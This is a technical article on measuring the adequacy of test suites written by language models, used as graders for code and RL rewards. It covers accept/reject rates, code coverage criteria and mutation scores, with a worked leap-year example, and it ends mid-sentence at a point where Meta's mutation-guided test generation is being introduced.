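# Measuring the adequacy of test suites written by language models

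## What a test suite does as a grader, and the two ways it can err

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. A test suite is a set of these tests. For decades, programmers used test suites mostly to find bugs in their own code. Language models now write many test suites, and many of these serve as graders, where a program counts as correct if it passes and wrong if it fails. Some of the graded programs come from models in training, which learn from the results. A suite is adequate if it is good enough for this job, and software engineers have several ways to measure adequacy.

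### From a test case to a verdict

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, breaks a test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is right. An input and its oracle make up a test case. The oracle is usually an expected output or an assertion, which is a condition the result must satisfy. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that calls a function max(a, b) with two numbers, where the oracle checks the returned value. Inputs are fairly easy to find, but right answers are harder because for most real programs nobody knows them in advance. Testers call this the oracle problem.

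The leap-year rule, which Mughal and Bilal also use, makes a convenient small example. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that years dividing by 100 are not leap years unless they also divide by 400. In Python, where % gives the remainder of a division, a correct program is:

```
def is_leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
```

A hurried programmer might write either of these two wrong leap-year programs. B1 returns `y % 4 == 0` and leaves out the rule about centuries, so it gives True for 1900. B2 returns `y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0` and leaves out the rule about 400, so it gives False for 2000. A small test suite S has two test cases: 2024 should give True, and 2023 should give False.

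When the rule is harder than this one, expected outputs often come from a reference solution, a program that somebody takes to be correct. The test writer runs it on each input and records what it returns. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) built tests for 26,600 programming-contest problems this way. A language model wrote inputs, or small programs that generate inputs, and the pipeline ran up to eight human-written solutions per problem on them. It kept the outputs when two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. For 25.4% of the problems, comparing text was not enough, for instance because the answer is a set whose elements can come in any order, so the model also wrote a function to decide whether two answers are equivalent. A reference solution can be wrong. If it were B2, the expected output for 2000 would be False, and every correct program would fail that test.

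The suite accepts a program only if it passes every test. In contest problems, the program must also finish within a time limit. The correct `is_leap` returns True for 2024 and False for 2023, so S accepts it. An extra test can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse, so adding tests never makes a suite accept more wrong programs or reject fewer correct ones.

### Four outcomes and two rates

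A program is either correct or wrong, and the test suite either accepts or rejects it. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of problems from major programming contests, so treats the whole suite as a binary classifier, where "positive" means "accepted".

| | Suite accepts | Suite rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is correct** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Program is wrong** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

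Two rates summarise the table, one for each row:

- true positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN), the share of correct programs that the suite accepts;
- true negative rate, TNR = TN / (TN + FP), the share of wrong programs that it rejects.

TPR measures the suite's correctness, or how reliably it accepts correct programs, while TNR measures its strictness, or how reliably it rejects wrong ones.

A false positive usually means that the tests don't include an input on which the program fails. B1 returns True for 2024 and False for 2023, so it passes S. He et al. describe a less obvious case, in which the task is to add up the path lengths from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path edge by edge, so its running time grows with the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. Random trees are shallow, so the program easily passes random tests. To make it exceed the time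 limit, the tests need a tree shaped like a chain, where the depth is about as large as the number of nodes.

False negatives come from faulty tests. Suppose a model adds a third test to S, "1900 should give True", because 1900 is divisible by 4. The enlarged suite rejects the correct `is_leap` and also B2, which is right about 1900. It accepts only B1, which shares the mistake. A test can also reject correct programs without containing a factual error. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that asks for a sorted list and does not mention the order of items with equal keys. A test that expects one particular order among those items is over-specified, meaning that it requires something the task description does not, so it fails programs that follow the description.

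Neither rate is very informative alone. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) mentions the test Assert(True), which cannot fail. A suite made of such tests has a perfect TPR and a TNR of zero. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which covers suites that grade patches (proposed repairs to existing software), notes that a suite that rejects every patch scores highly on wrong patches and fails on correct ones. The benchmark also keeps all 619 tasks in the denominator, so that a suite cannot improve its score by crashing and having those tasks excluded. Some researchers combine the two rates into one figure, such as the Youden index, TPR + TNR − 1.

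He and colleagues report precision instead of TNR. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of accepted programs that are correct. This is what a user of the accepted programs cares about, but it depends on the mix of programs as well as on the suite. For example, if a suite with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 80% grades 20 correct and 80 wrong programs, it accepts 18 correct and 16 wrong ones, a precision of 53%. If the same suite grades 80 correct and 20 wrong programs, it accepts 72 correct and 4 wrong ones, and the precision is 95%. He and colleagues find an average precision of 79.2% on programs by the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 93.2% on programs by GPT-4o, with tests for the same problems. Part of that gap may reflect that GPT-4o writes fewer wrong programs.

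TPR and TNR do not depend on the proportion of correct programs in the pool used to score the suite, but they do depend on which programs it contains. *AetherCode* reports 100% on both rates over more than 30,000 human-written solutions, with at least 5 correct and 20 wrong ones per problem. These high rates are partly true by construction, because 67 contest experts wrote tests specifically to fail the wrong solutions in the pool, and a new wrong program might still pass. Apparently for this reason, a second team of experienced problem-setters audited the tests, paying particular attention to problems with fewer than 50 wrong solutions.

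The labels can also be wrong. *CodeHacker* (2026), a system that writes tests to break contest solutions, computes both rates against the verdicts of an earlier suite. If the earlier suite was weak, some of the programs it labeled correct are wrong, and a new test that correctly rejects them gets a lower measured TPR.

### "Positive" has two meanings in the literature

Papers on this subject use "false positive" for opposite mistakes. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) and in work by He and colleagues, it means a wrong program that passes. Harman and colleagues aim to catch bugs, so they treat a failing test as the positive event, and a false positive is a test that fails when it should have passed. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (2024) also uses the term this way, for correct programs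 that fail because of a wrong oracle or an illegal input. These are false negatives in the table above.

People confuse the rates as well as the terms. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) took failing tests to engineers 41 times, and the engineers confirmed 8 real bugs. The resulting 19.5% is called a true positive rate, but it is a precision, the share of alarms that were genuine. From here on, "positive" means "accepted".

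### Why language models write the tests, and what they get to see

The main reason is that training needs far more tests than people have published. He and colleagues found that the human-written tests for most contest problems are proprietary and impossible to collect. A researcher can submit a program to the contest's website and get a verdict, but this is much too slow for training. Their own pipeline cost an average of $0.23 per problem in GPT-4o fees, or about $6,000 for a dataset of that size. AI companies also use generated tests to train their own models. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes using internal models to propose several candidate tests per task, keeping those with the highest agreement among independently generated solutions, and training on the result without human annotation. Agreement is easy to compute, but it is not quite evidence of correctness.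 If most of the generated leap-year programs resembled B2, the majority answer for the year 2000 would be False. Research on the practice has grown too, with Chu and colleagues counting 8 publications on unit-test generation with language models in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 75 in 2025. Tests that are both sound and discriminative, meaning that they have both a high TPR and a high TNR, remain scarce, according to *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

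The test-writing model may see the task description, the code, or both, which affects the mistakes it is likely to make. With only a description, it has to work out the right answers itself. Seeing the code helps it write tests that run, but it may copy its expected outputs from what the code currently does. A model that saw only B1 could record True as the expected output for 1900, and the test would then pass B1 and fail a correct program. Mughal and Bilal note that an oracle based on the implementation can catch later changes but not a fault that is already there. Just over half of the studies in their review reach a verdict without a specification. Seeing a reference solution can also make the tests too narrow. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), a pipeline that builds training tasks for agents working at a command line, writes its tests after the solution, and according to its documentation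 such tests can easily fit that one solution and reject other valid ones. Liang and colleagues add that the information used in training matters too, as well as what the model sees when it writes the tests. PyTester, for example, writes tests from a description and a function signature, but its training rewards came from running reference programs. A description generated from buggy code may not be independent of that code either.

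### How a verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly released family of models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the case in which a fixed checking procedure supplies the score, in place of a second model trained on human preferences. It applied the method to mathematics and instruction following, giving 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for any other, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For code, the checking procedure is typically a test suite. He and colleagues use the simplest version, in which a program gets a reward of 1 if it passes all tests and 0 otherwise, so any error in the suite's grading is also an error in the reward.

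Many RLVR systems turn these rewards into updates with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) proposed. For each task the model writes a group of answers, 64 of them in that work, and each answer gets an advantage, which says how strongly training should encourage or discourage it:

advantage of answer i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

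Suppose the model writes eight programs and the suite accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted program has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If one of the accepted programs is a false positive, it gets the same +1.73 as the correct one. If all eight programs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the optimization signal fades. This happens when a task is much too easy or too hard for the model, and it would also happen with a suite that accepts everything or rejects everything.

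### The question of fitness

TPR and TNR describe a grader fairly directly, but they require programs already labelled correct or wrong, and a new training task may have none. Engineers therefore also use measures that need only a program to run the tests on. Coverage is the share of the program's code that runs during the tests. Mutation score is the share of small, deliberately planted faults that make at least one test fail. Both are indirect measures of how well a test suite grades. Harman and colleagues observe that a test can raise coverage even if its assertion is equivalent to Assert(True), and at Meta they report added coverage as something to track but not to target.

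Training a test writer on such a number makes the number a target, whether or not it is a good one. Xu and colleagues, for instance, already train a test generator by reinforcement learning, first to agree with reference solutions and then to find inputs on which another model's current programs fail. We therefore need to know which numbers show that a suite is fit to grade, and which of those still show it once someone trains a model to raise them.

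## Code coverage: how much of the program the tests run

Measuring code coverage requires only the tests and one program to run them on, usually the reference solution, so it needs no labelled programs. Coverage matters because a test cannot expose a fault in code it never runs.

### How a tool measures coverage

Coverage.py, a tool for Python programs, works in three phases. While the tests run, it listens to the Python interpreter and records the number of each line that executes. It then works out which lines could have run, mostly from a table of line numbers that Python keeps in compiled files. Finally it divides one count by the other:

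statement coverage = statements that ran / statements that could have run

Coverage.py's *FAQ and other help* gives the example of a program with 1,514 statements, of which the tests missed 901. The tests ran the other 613, so coverage is 613 / 1,514, or 40.49%. A program can have some coverage without any tests, because Python executes the `def` line of every function when it loads the file.

To measure branch coverage, the tool pairs each line that runs with the line that runs next. A line is a branch if more than one line can follow it, as with an `if` statement, and each possible next line counts as one outcome.

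branch coverage = branch outcomes that occurred / possible branch outcomes

A small function in Coverage.py's *Branch coverage measurement* shows the difference between statement and branch coverage. It sets y to 10 if x is true, then returns y. A test with x = 1 runs every line, so statement coverage is 100%, but the `if` condition is never false, so branch coverage is only 50%. The untested branch contains a bug, since with x = 0 the function tries to return y before it has a value.

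A figure labelled just "coverage" may combine several measures. When branch measurement is on, Coverage.py's total combines statements and branch outcomes in one fraction. In an example from its documentation, the tests run 9 of 114 statements (7.9%) and 5 of 16 branch outcomes (31.25%), for a total of 14 / 130, or 10.8%. The formula in OpenClover's *How are the Clover coverage percentages calculated?* also counts the methods that the tests entered. Percentages from different tools are therefore not quite comparable.

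### The leap-year program under stricter criteria

Suite S checks that 2024 gives True and 2023 gives False. The one-line version of `is_leap` has two statements, the `def` and the `return`, and both run, so statement coverage is 100%. Measuring branches as well doesn't change this result, because Coverage.py counts only jumps between lines and no line in this function has two possible successors.

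Yet the condition `y % 400 == 0` never runs, because Python stops evaluating an `and` or an `or` as soon as the result is settled. For 2023, the first condition is false, so Python skips the rest. For 2024, the first two conditions are true, so Python skips the third. S would still pass with 100% coverage if the third condition were an expression that crashes. Ned Batchelder, who maintains Coverage.py, gives a similar example in *Wicked hack*. A function tests `(a % 2 == 0) or (a % 0 == 0)`, and two tests with even numbers cover every line, but any odd number would cause a division by zero.

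The result also depends on how the programmer lays out the code. This version follows the same rule:

```
def is_leap(y):
    if y % 4 != 0:
        return False
    if y % 100 != 0:
        return True
    return y % 400 == 0
```

S now runs 5 of 6 statements (83%) and 3 of 4 branch outcomes (75%), although neither the suite nor the program's behaviour has changed.

Some criteria look inside the expression instead. A condition is a part that is true or false by itself, such as `y % 4 == 0`, and a decision is the whole expression. Condition coverage asks whether each condition has been both true and false:

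condition coverage = condition outcomes that occurred / (2 × number of conditions)

S makes the first condition true and false, the second only true, and the third neither, so it scores 3 / 6. Even full condition coverage can miss many mistakes. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) give the example of the decision "A or B" in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. One test with both conditions true and one with both false give each condition and the decision both values. But these tests would give the same results if the programmer had written "A and B", or just "A".

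Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which some papers shorten to modified condition coverage, closes this gap. It requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision independently of the others:

MC/DC = conditions shown to change the decision independently / number of conditions

For "A or B", three tests are enough: only A true, only B true, and neither true. For `is_leap`, four years are enough. The table lists the value of every condition, including conditions that Python would skip.

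| Year | Divides by 4 | Does not divide by 100 | Divides by 400 | Leap year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | false | true | false | False |
| 2024 | true | true | false | True |
| 1900 | true | false | false | False |
| 2000 | true | false | true | True |

Each year differs from the one above it in exactly one condition, and the answer changes each time. S contains only the first pair, so its MC/DC is 1 / 3. The full set, with the right expected outputs, also rejects both wrong programs, since B1 fails on 1900 and B2 fails on 2000. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 36 independent conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, and testing every combination takes about 69 billion.

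None of these criteria can detect missing code. B1 has just one condition, `y % 4 == 0`, and S makes it both true and false, so S scores 100% on all four criteria when measured on B1. B1 is still wrong because it has no rule about centuries, and leaving a rule out of the code does not lower coverage. Hayhurst and colleagues likewise point out that tests written from the code cannot reveal that the programmer left out a requirement. This is a problem when a model writes tests for code that may be faulty.

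Coverage also doesn't measure whether the tests catch programs that are too slow. In the tree problem from He and colleagues, a chain-shaped tree makes the naive program exceed its time limit, but the program may run exactly the same lines on a random tree.

### Code can run without any check on the result

Coverage depends on which code the tests run and hardly at all on the oracle. If a model writes tests for the four years in the table but each test asserts only that the result is not None, the suite has 100% coverage by every criterion above. Yet B1, B2 and a program that returns False for every year would all pass it.

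Developers write such tests too. *Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) gives an example from a Java library for command-line programs. The library's `Option.toString` method builds a text description of an option, and the tests cover all eight of its branch outcomes. But they check only that the text exists and begins with a certain prefix. For seven of the eight outcomes, the researchers could force the program down the other path without making any test fail.

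A test with a wrong oracle can still raise coverage. The test "1900 should give True" fails on the correct `is_leap`, but only after the function has evaluated all three conditions, so adding it to S raises condition coverage from 3 / 6 to 5 / 6. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,320 tests by four language models. Incorrect assertions account for 15.6% of the test failures, and Shi and colleagues note that these tests can still contribute to coverage. An evaluator can avoid this by counting only tests that pass on the reference solution, but this doesn't exclude tests whose assertions are too weak.

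### Checked coverage

Schuler and Zeller (2011), in *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, proposed an early remedy, which is to count a statement only if it contributed to a value that some oracle checks:

checked coverage = statements that influenced a checked value / statements that could have run

To find these statements, their tool records a run of the tests and works backwards from each assertion. It collects the statements that produced the checked value, then the statements that produced the inputs to those, and so on. It also includes any `if` that determined whether one of these statements ran. The resulting set is called a dynamic backward slice.

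Their example is a function that returns the larger of two numbers and also increments a counter of calls. The test checks that max(5, 4) returns 5. We can trace the returned value back to the assignment `maxVal = a`, which ran because of the comparison `a > b`. The counter did not affect the result, and the `else` part never ran. If we count five statements (the counter, the comparison, the two assignments and the return), four ran and three affected the result, so statement coverage is 4 / 5 and checked coverage is 3 / 5.

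Schuler and Zeller found that statement coverage averaged 67% and checked coverage 43% on seven open-source Java projects. They also deleted assertions at random to see how each measure responded. Deleting 75% of the assertions lowered checked coverage by an average of 23% of its original value and mutation score by 14%, while statement coverage changed least.

Checked coverage is good at finding tests with no oracle, but much worse at telling a weak oracle from a strong one. In one study, a test ran 83% of the statements in a parser and checked nothing, so its checked coverage was 0%. Adding a single assertion that the result was not null raised this to 65%. The increase was large because most of the parser influences whether there is a result, but the test would still pass if the parser returned a wrong result that was not null.

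Rahman and colleagues therefore used a direct experiment instead of influence. For each branch outcome that the tests covered, they forced the program to take the other path and checked whether a test failed. On eleven Java projects, 18% of the covered outcomes could be changed without any failure. A third of the methods with complete branch coverage contained at least one such outcome. They also compared their results with slicing on six of the projects, where 19% of the outcomes that slicing counted as checked could be changed without a test failing. The slicing tool made the opposite mistake even more often, failing to count 4,763 outcomes whose change did make a test fail. One reason is that when a branch skips an action, the slice may have no value to follow.

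The researchers inspected 22 of these outcomes and found that 11 needed a different input, 8 made no difference to the relevant result, and 1 was an artefact of the measurement. Only 2 produced a visible difference that the tests did not check, so the 18% is not a count of bad assertions.

### Averaging over functions or pooling all lines

A benchmark has many functions and needs one number. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, compute it in two ways. The average takes the coverage of each function and then the mean, so every function has equal weight. The accumulated figure pools all the functions, dividing everything that ran by everything that could have run, so long functions weigh more. The two can rank test writers differently, as in this invented case with one short and one long function:

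| | Short function (10 statements) | Long function (90 statements) | Average | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test writer X | 10 run (100%) | 36 run (40%) | 70% | 46% |
| Test writer Y | 5 run (50%) | 72 run (80%) | 65% | 77% |

X has the higher average, but Y has a much higher pooled figure. The two measures also differ widely in real data. Rahman and colleagues report that the tests of their eleven projects cover a pooled 64.1% of all branch outcomes. The mean of the projects' percentages is about 77%. Most of the gap comes from one charting library, which has 44% of all the outcomes and only 46.8% coverage.

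The choice between averaging over functions and pooling them can also change a study's conclusions. Zhao and colleagues asked whether statement coverage and modified condition coverage rise and fall together across test suites written by language models. The correlation was 0.89 when averaged over functions but 0.32 when pooled. Reporting only statement coverage, the simpler measure, would be reasonable given the first figure but not the second. For test suites that grade separate training tasks, the average seems the better choice, because a task isn't more important for having a long reference solution.

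### Saturation

On short functions, almost any reasonable set of tests runs nearly every line, so coverage doesn't separate good suites from bad ones. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared four test generators on 204 Java functions. Two were versions of EvoSuite, an older tool that searches for tests automatically, and two used the language model Llama 3.3. The table gives the results for the 100 functions that solve medium and hard programming puzzles.

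| Generator | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 99.0% | 98.9% | 58.9% |
| EvoSuite, aiming at mutants | 98.1% | 98.7% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.3, plain prompt | 96.3% | 92.7% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.3, shown the mutants | 98.4% | 94.8% | 89.1% |

The line coverage figures are within three percentage points of each other, and Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in coverage. The mutation scores differ by 31 points, and the suites with the highest coverage have poor mutation scores. For one function, a suite with 100% line and branch coverage caught 4% of the mutants. This contrast between coverage and mutation score is probably somewhat larger than it would be on ordinary code, because the researchers removed functions on which both EvoSuite and their own method caught every mutant. Still, many of the programs that models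 write in training are answers to puzzles like these, so coverage is likely to saturate often there. A stricter coverage criterion is harder to saturate, but it can still happen, as it does with the four leap-year tests that contain the useless assertion.

### What low coverage proves

Low coverage is strong evidence that a test suite is incomplete, but high coverage is only weak evidence that it is good. In the projects that Rahman and colleagues studied, the tests left 36% of branch outcomes unexecuted, so no assertion in those suites could catch a fault that appears only when one of those outcomes occurs. The main exception is code that cannot run under any input, which lowers the coverage percentage but cannot cause a failure. Batchelder (2007) makes the same distinction in *Flaws in coverage measurement*, saying that a report below 100% points to code that needs a test, while 100% "doesn't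 really mean much".

Coverage also takes little computation to measure. A coverage tool needs only one run of the suite, whereas Rahman and colleagues had to generate an altered program for each of 51,382 branch outcomes. Recent versions of Python reduce the computation further by letting Coverage.py stop monitoring a line once it has run.

DO-178B, the aviation software standard that Hayhurst and colleagues explain, requires statement coverage for the three most critical levels of software, decision coverage for the top two, and MC/DC for the top level only. Engineers first write tests from the requirements, then measure coverage to find code that those tests missed. They write any additional tests from the requirements too, because tests written from the code could raise coverage while confirming the code's mistakes.

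## Mutation score: how many small injected faults the tests catch

A test suite can run every line of a program and check almost nothing. Mutation testing also measures how well the suite checks the program. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small fault, then runs the tests on each copy and records whether any test fails. Like coverage, this requires only the tests and one program, because the tool generates the faulty copies itself.

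### From operators to a score

Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and the rules for making mutants are called mutation operators. PIT, a common tool for Java, has operators that replace `+` with `-`, turn `<` into `<=`, negate a condition, make a function always return `true`, or delete a call to a method that returns nothing. The tool applies each operator wherever it fits, with one change per mutant, and runs the suite on every mutant. The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails; otherwise, the mutant survives.

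The changes are small because testers assume that most buggy programs are nearly correct, and that a test sensitive enough to catch simple faults will usually catch complicated ones too. Whether mutants are good substitutes for real bugs is an empirical question.

Stryker Mutator's *Mutant states and metrics*, the documentation of another tool, counts a mutant as detected if it makes the tests time out and excludes it from the score if it does not compile. Timeouts can account for most of a score. *LLMorpheus* (Tip, Bell and Schäfer, 2025) reports a mutation score of 97% for a small JavaScript package that compresses folders, but only 23 of the 100 mutants made a test fail, while another 74 timed out.

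There are two versions of the score, and Zhao and colleagues report both:

- raw mutation score = killed mutants / all mutants;
- normalized mutation score = killed mutants / mutants in code that the tests run.

The raw score falls if the tests miss part of the code or if their checks are weak. The normalized score leaves out the code that the tests miss, so it better measures the checks, but it can be high even if the suite runs little of the code. For example, if a program has 100 mutants and a suite reaches 10 of them and kills 9, its normalized score is 90% but its raw score is 9%. The raw score seems more relevant for a suite that grades programs, because the suite will accept a wrong program whether it missed the faulty code or ran it without a proper check.

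### Seven mutants of the leap-year program

The one-line function `is_leap` returns `y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)`. Suite S checks that it gives True for 2024 and False for 2023. The table lists seven mutants of `is_leap` and, for each mutant, a year that kills it.

| Change | Year that kills the mutant | Is the year in S? |
|---|---|---|
| `and` → `or` | 2023 | yes |
| `or` → `and` | 2024 | yes |
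| `!=` → `==` | 2024 | yes |
| `4` → `5` | 2024 | yes |
| `100` → `101` | 1900 | no |
| `400` → `401` | 2000 | no |
| `400` → `16` | none | – |

The last mutant is equivalent, meaning that it behaves exactly like the original. The condition about 400 affects the answer only for multiples of 100. Such a year is 100 × k, or 4 × 25 × k, so it is divisible by 16 exactly when 25 × k is divisible by 4. Since 25 is odd, this happens exactly when k is divisible by 4, which makes the year a multiple of 400.

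S therefore has a raw score of 4/7, or 57%. Excluding the equivalent mutant raises it to 4/6, or 67%. If we add tests for the years 1900 and 2000 with the right expected outputs, the suite kills all six non-equivalent mutants. Tests for these two years also reject the wrong programs B1 and B2.

The normalized score of S depends on how finely the tool records coverage. A tool that records which lines ran counts all seven mutants as reached, giving 4/7. But S never evaluates the condition about 400, so a tool that records which conditions were evaluated would leave out the two mutants that change that number, giving 4/5.

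Mutation testing also reveals useless assertions that coverage misses. If the tests for all four years assert only that the result is not None, they kill none of the seven mutants.

### Why the suite must first pass on the original program

A failing test shows that a mutant is faulty only if the same test passes on the original program. Mutation tools therefore need a suite in which every test passes on that program.

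This requirement makes the score meaningless if the original program is buggy. Suppose the original is B1, which returns `y % 4 == 0`. The test "1900 should give False" is correct, but it fails on B1, so we have to remove it before computing the score. The remaining suite S kills the mutants `==` → `!=` and `4` → `5`, so it scores 100% on those two. Zhao and colleagues point out that the procedure excludes exactly the tests that reveal the bug, so they do not compute mutation scores for buggy programs.

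Automatic repair of failing tests can make correct tests wrong if the program has a bug. MutGen, a test generator built by Wang and colleagues, uses a language model to fix tests that fail on the original program. When a test's expected value differs from the value the program returned, the model is instructed to replace the expected value with the returned one. This fixes the test if the program is correct. But if the original program were B1, it would turn the correct test for 1900 into the faulty "1900 should give True". The faulty test would also raise the mutation score, because it kills one of B1's mutants. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the original code is correct.

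For test suites that grade training tasks, the program that gets mutated is normally the reference solution, so a mutation score is only as trustworthy as that solution. Accepting the reference solution is little evidence that a suite will accept other correct programs.

### Equivalent, duplicate and trivially killed mutants

We can think of the mutants as a pool of wrong programs, and of the mutation score as the suite's true negative rate on that pool. An equivalent mutant is then a correct program that the tool has mislabelled as wrong. No algorithm can find all such errors, because it is undecidable in general whether two programs behave identically.

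*Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Python projects. One mutant replaces `len(unknown) == 0` with `len(unknown) <= 0`, which makes no difference because a length is never negative. Another changes how many times a program splits a text at line breaks, although the program uses only the first line. A tester could still kill this mutant by passing in a custom string object that raises an error unless the program specifies exactly one split. But that test would be over-specified, because it would reject any correct program that found the first line in another way. Raising the raw score to 100% can therefore make a suite less correct.

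Equivalent mutants make up a larger share of the surviving mutants as a suite improves, because no test can kill them. One of the three mutants that survive S is equivalent, and after we add 1900 and 2000 to S, it is the only survivor. Two suites for the same program have the same maximum score, so we can still rank them. Scores of 85% on one program and 90% on another are harder to compare, because the first program may just have a higher proportion of equivalent mutants.

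Asking a language model which mutants are equivalent worked badly in the experiments of Straubinger and colleagues. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to write tests for 7,380 mutants and let it declare a mutant equivalent. It did so for 2,427 mutants in at least one version of their method, but generated tests killed 1,685 of these. They examined 122 of the remaining 742 by hand and found that only 24 were equivalent, which suggests that about 146 of the 2,427 were. If they had believed the model, they would have thrown out nearly 2,300 useful mutants, most likely including many of the harder ones, and the score would have been too high. Current models are probably better at this.

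Duplicate mutants distort the score because the same fault counts more than once. In `is_leap`, changing `or` to `and` produces a program that returns False for every year, because every year divisible by 400 is also divisible by 100. An operator that replaces the returned value with False would produce a program that behaves the same way. Including both mutants would raise the score of S from 4/7 to 5/8 even though the tests are unchanged.

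Many mutants are also so badly broken that almost any test kills them. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) ran the Python tool mutmut on the 164 short problems of the benchmark HumanEval. Of its 2,841 mutants, 1,063 did not compile or timed out. The benchmark's original tests, about eight per problem, killed 1,473 of the remaining 1,778. An extended suite with about 80 times as many tests killed only another 126. By these counts, the original tests have a mutation score of 83% and the extended suite 90%. The much larger suite scores only seven points higher because the original tests already kill most of the mutants.

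### What it costs

The main drawback of mutation testing is its running time, since tests have to run on each mutant separately. When Tip and colleagues applied the tool StrykerJS to 13 JavaScript packages, the runs took from under a minute to almost two hours. They left out one package that would have taken about ten hours, and a library for working with files because its mutants were corrupting their computer's file system. Mutants of such code need to run in isolation.

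Mutation testing takes much less computation on short reference solutions. The programming puzzles that Wang and colleagues used have an average of 11 or 19 mutants each, depending on the collection, so a mutation score takes perhaps twenty runs of a small suite. The human work is a larger burden, because somebody has to determine whether each surviving mutant reveals a gap in the tests or is an equivalent mutant.

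### Feeding surviving mutants back to the model

A surviving mutant shows a specific fault that the tests miss, so MutGen uses surviving mutants to prompt a model for better tests. It first removes the program's comments, because comments such as "You have to write a function" can lead the model to write the function again instead of testing it, and has the model summarize the program in one to three sentences. PIT then makes the mutants, and the prompt lists the surviving ones with the line, the operator and the changed code. The model writes new tests and tries to repair any that fail on the original program. PIT scores the enlarged suite, and the cycle repeats up to four times.

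One of the programs checks whether a date is valid. For April it rejects a day if `day < 1 || day > 30`. A mutant changes the first part to `day <= 1`, so it wrongly rejects April 1. With an ordinary prompt, the model tended to test April 0 and days well inside the month, where the mutant and the original give the same result. Its suite killed 53% of the mutants, and further rounds with the same prompt did not help. MutGen's first suite killed 70%, and after two rounds it had killed all of them.

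Wang and colleagues found similar gains across their whole set of Java functions. On the HumanEval functions, one run of MutGen raised the average mutation score from 77.9% with a plain prompt to 89.5%. On the harder LeetCode puzzles, the gain was 19 percentage points. After four rounds, MutGen's tests had killed 93.3% of all mutants in the HumanEval functions and 94.7% in the LeetCode puzzles.

Feedback about mutants accounted for only part of MutGen's score. When components were removed one at a time, leaving out the summary appeared to reduce the final score more than leaving out the feedback. The share of mutants killed also varied by mutation operator. On the HumanEval functions, MutGen killed 97.5% of mutants with a negated condition but only 18 of 26 in which PIT had deleted a method call. Deleting a call often changes something other than the returned value, which a test that checks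 only the returned value will miss.

Showing the model the results of running its tests also helps. Straubinger and colleagues gave the model one mutant at a time and asked for a test to kill it. A single attempt per mutant produced suites with a mutation score of about 60%. Allowing up to ten attempts, with the test results shown after each one, raised the score to about 80% and the cost for all 7,380 mutants from $5 to $37. Asking the model to first state hypotheses and run experiments cost even more and gave about the same score. Most of the successful tests came in the first three or four attempts, so a lower limit would probably save money and reduce the score only slightly.

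These figures are partly circular, because the generator targets mutants and the evaluation counts them. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by scoring the final suites on 50 real bugs from Java projects. The system detected 27 of the bugs with a description of each surviving mutant in the prompt, 20 with only a statement that some mutants had survived, and 17 with a list of unexecuted lines instead of mutants. The sample is small, but the results suggest that details about the mutants help the system catch real bugs as well as raise the mutation score.

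### Mutants written by language models

Fixed operators can make only the changes programmed into them. Most tools do not replace a call to one function with a call to another, for instance, because there are too many possible replacements. A language model can choose a few plausible ones. Tip and colleagues built a tool that replaces a piece of code with the word "PLACEHOLDER" and asks a model for three buggy ways to fill it. In one of the resulting mutants, a program waits for the event `end` when it should wait for `close`, a mistake that StrykerJS has no operator for.

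However, language models produce more unusable suggestions. Of 9,967 suggestions from CodeLlama, an early code model, 29% were not valid JavaScript. In samples of surviving mutants examined by hand, about 20% of the model's were equivalent to the original code, compared with about 1% of StrykerJS's.

Meta uses model-written mutants to produce tests for its own apps. In Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025), the company explains that mutation testing had been hard to deploy at its scale, but that it had plenty of data on past bugs to guide a model. Its system, Automated Compliance Hardener (ACH), makes relatively few mutants and aims them at one kind of problem. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, describe how it worked on privacy:

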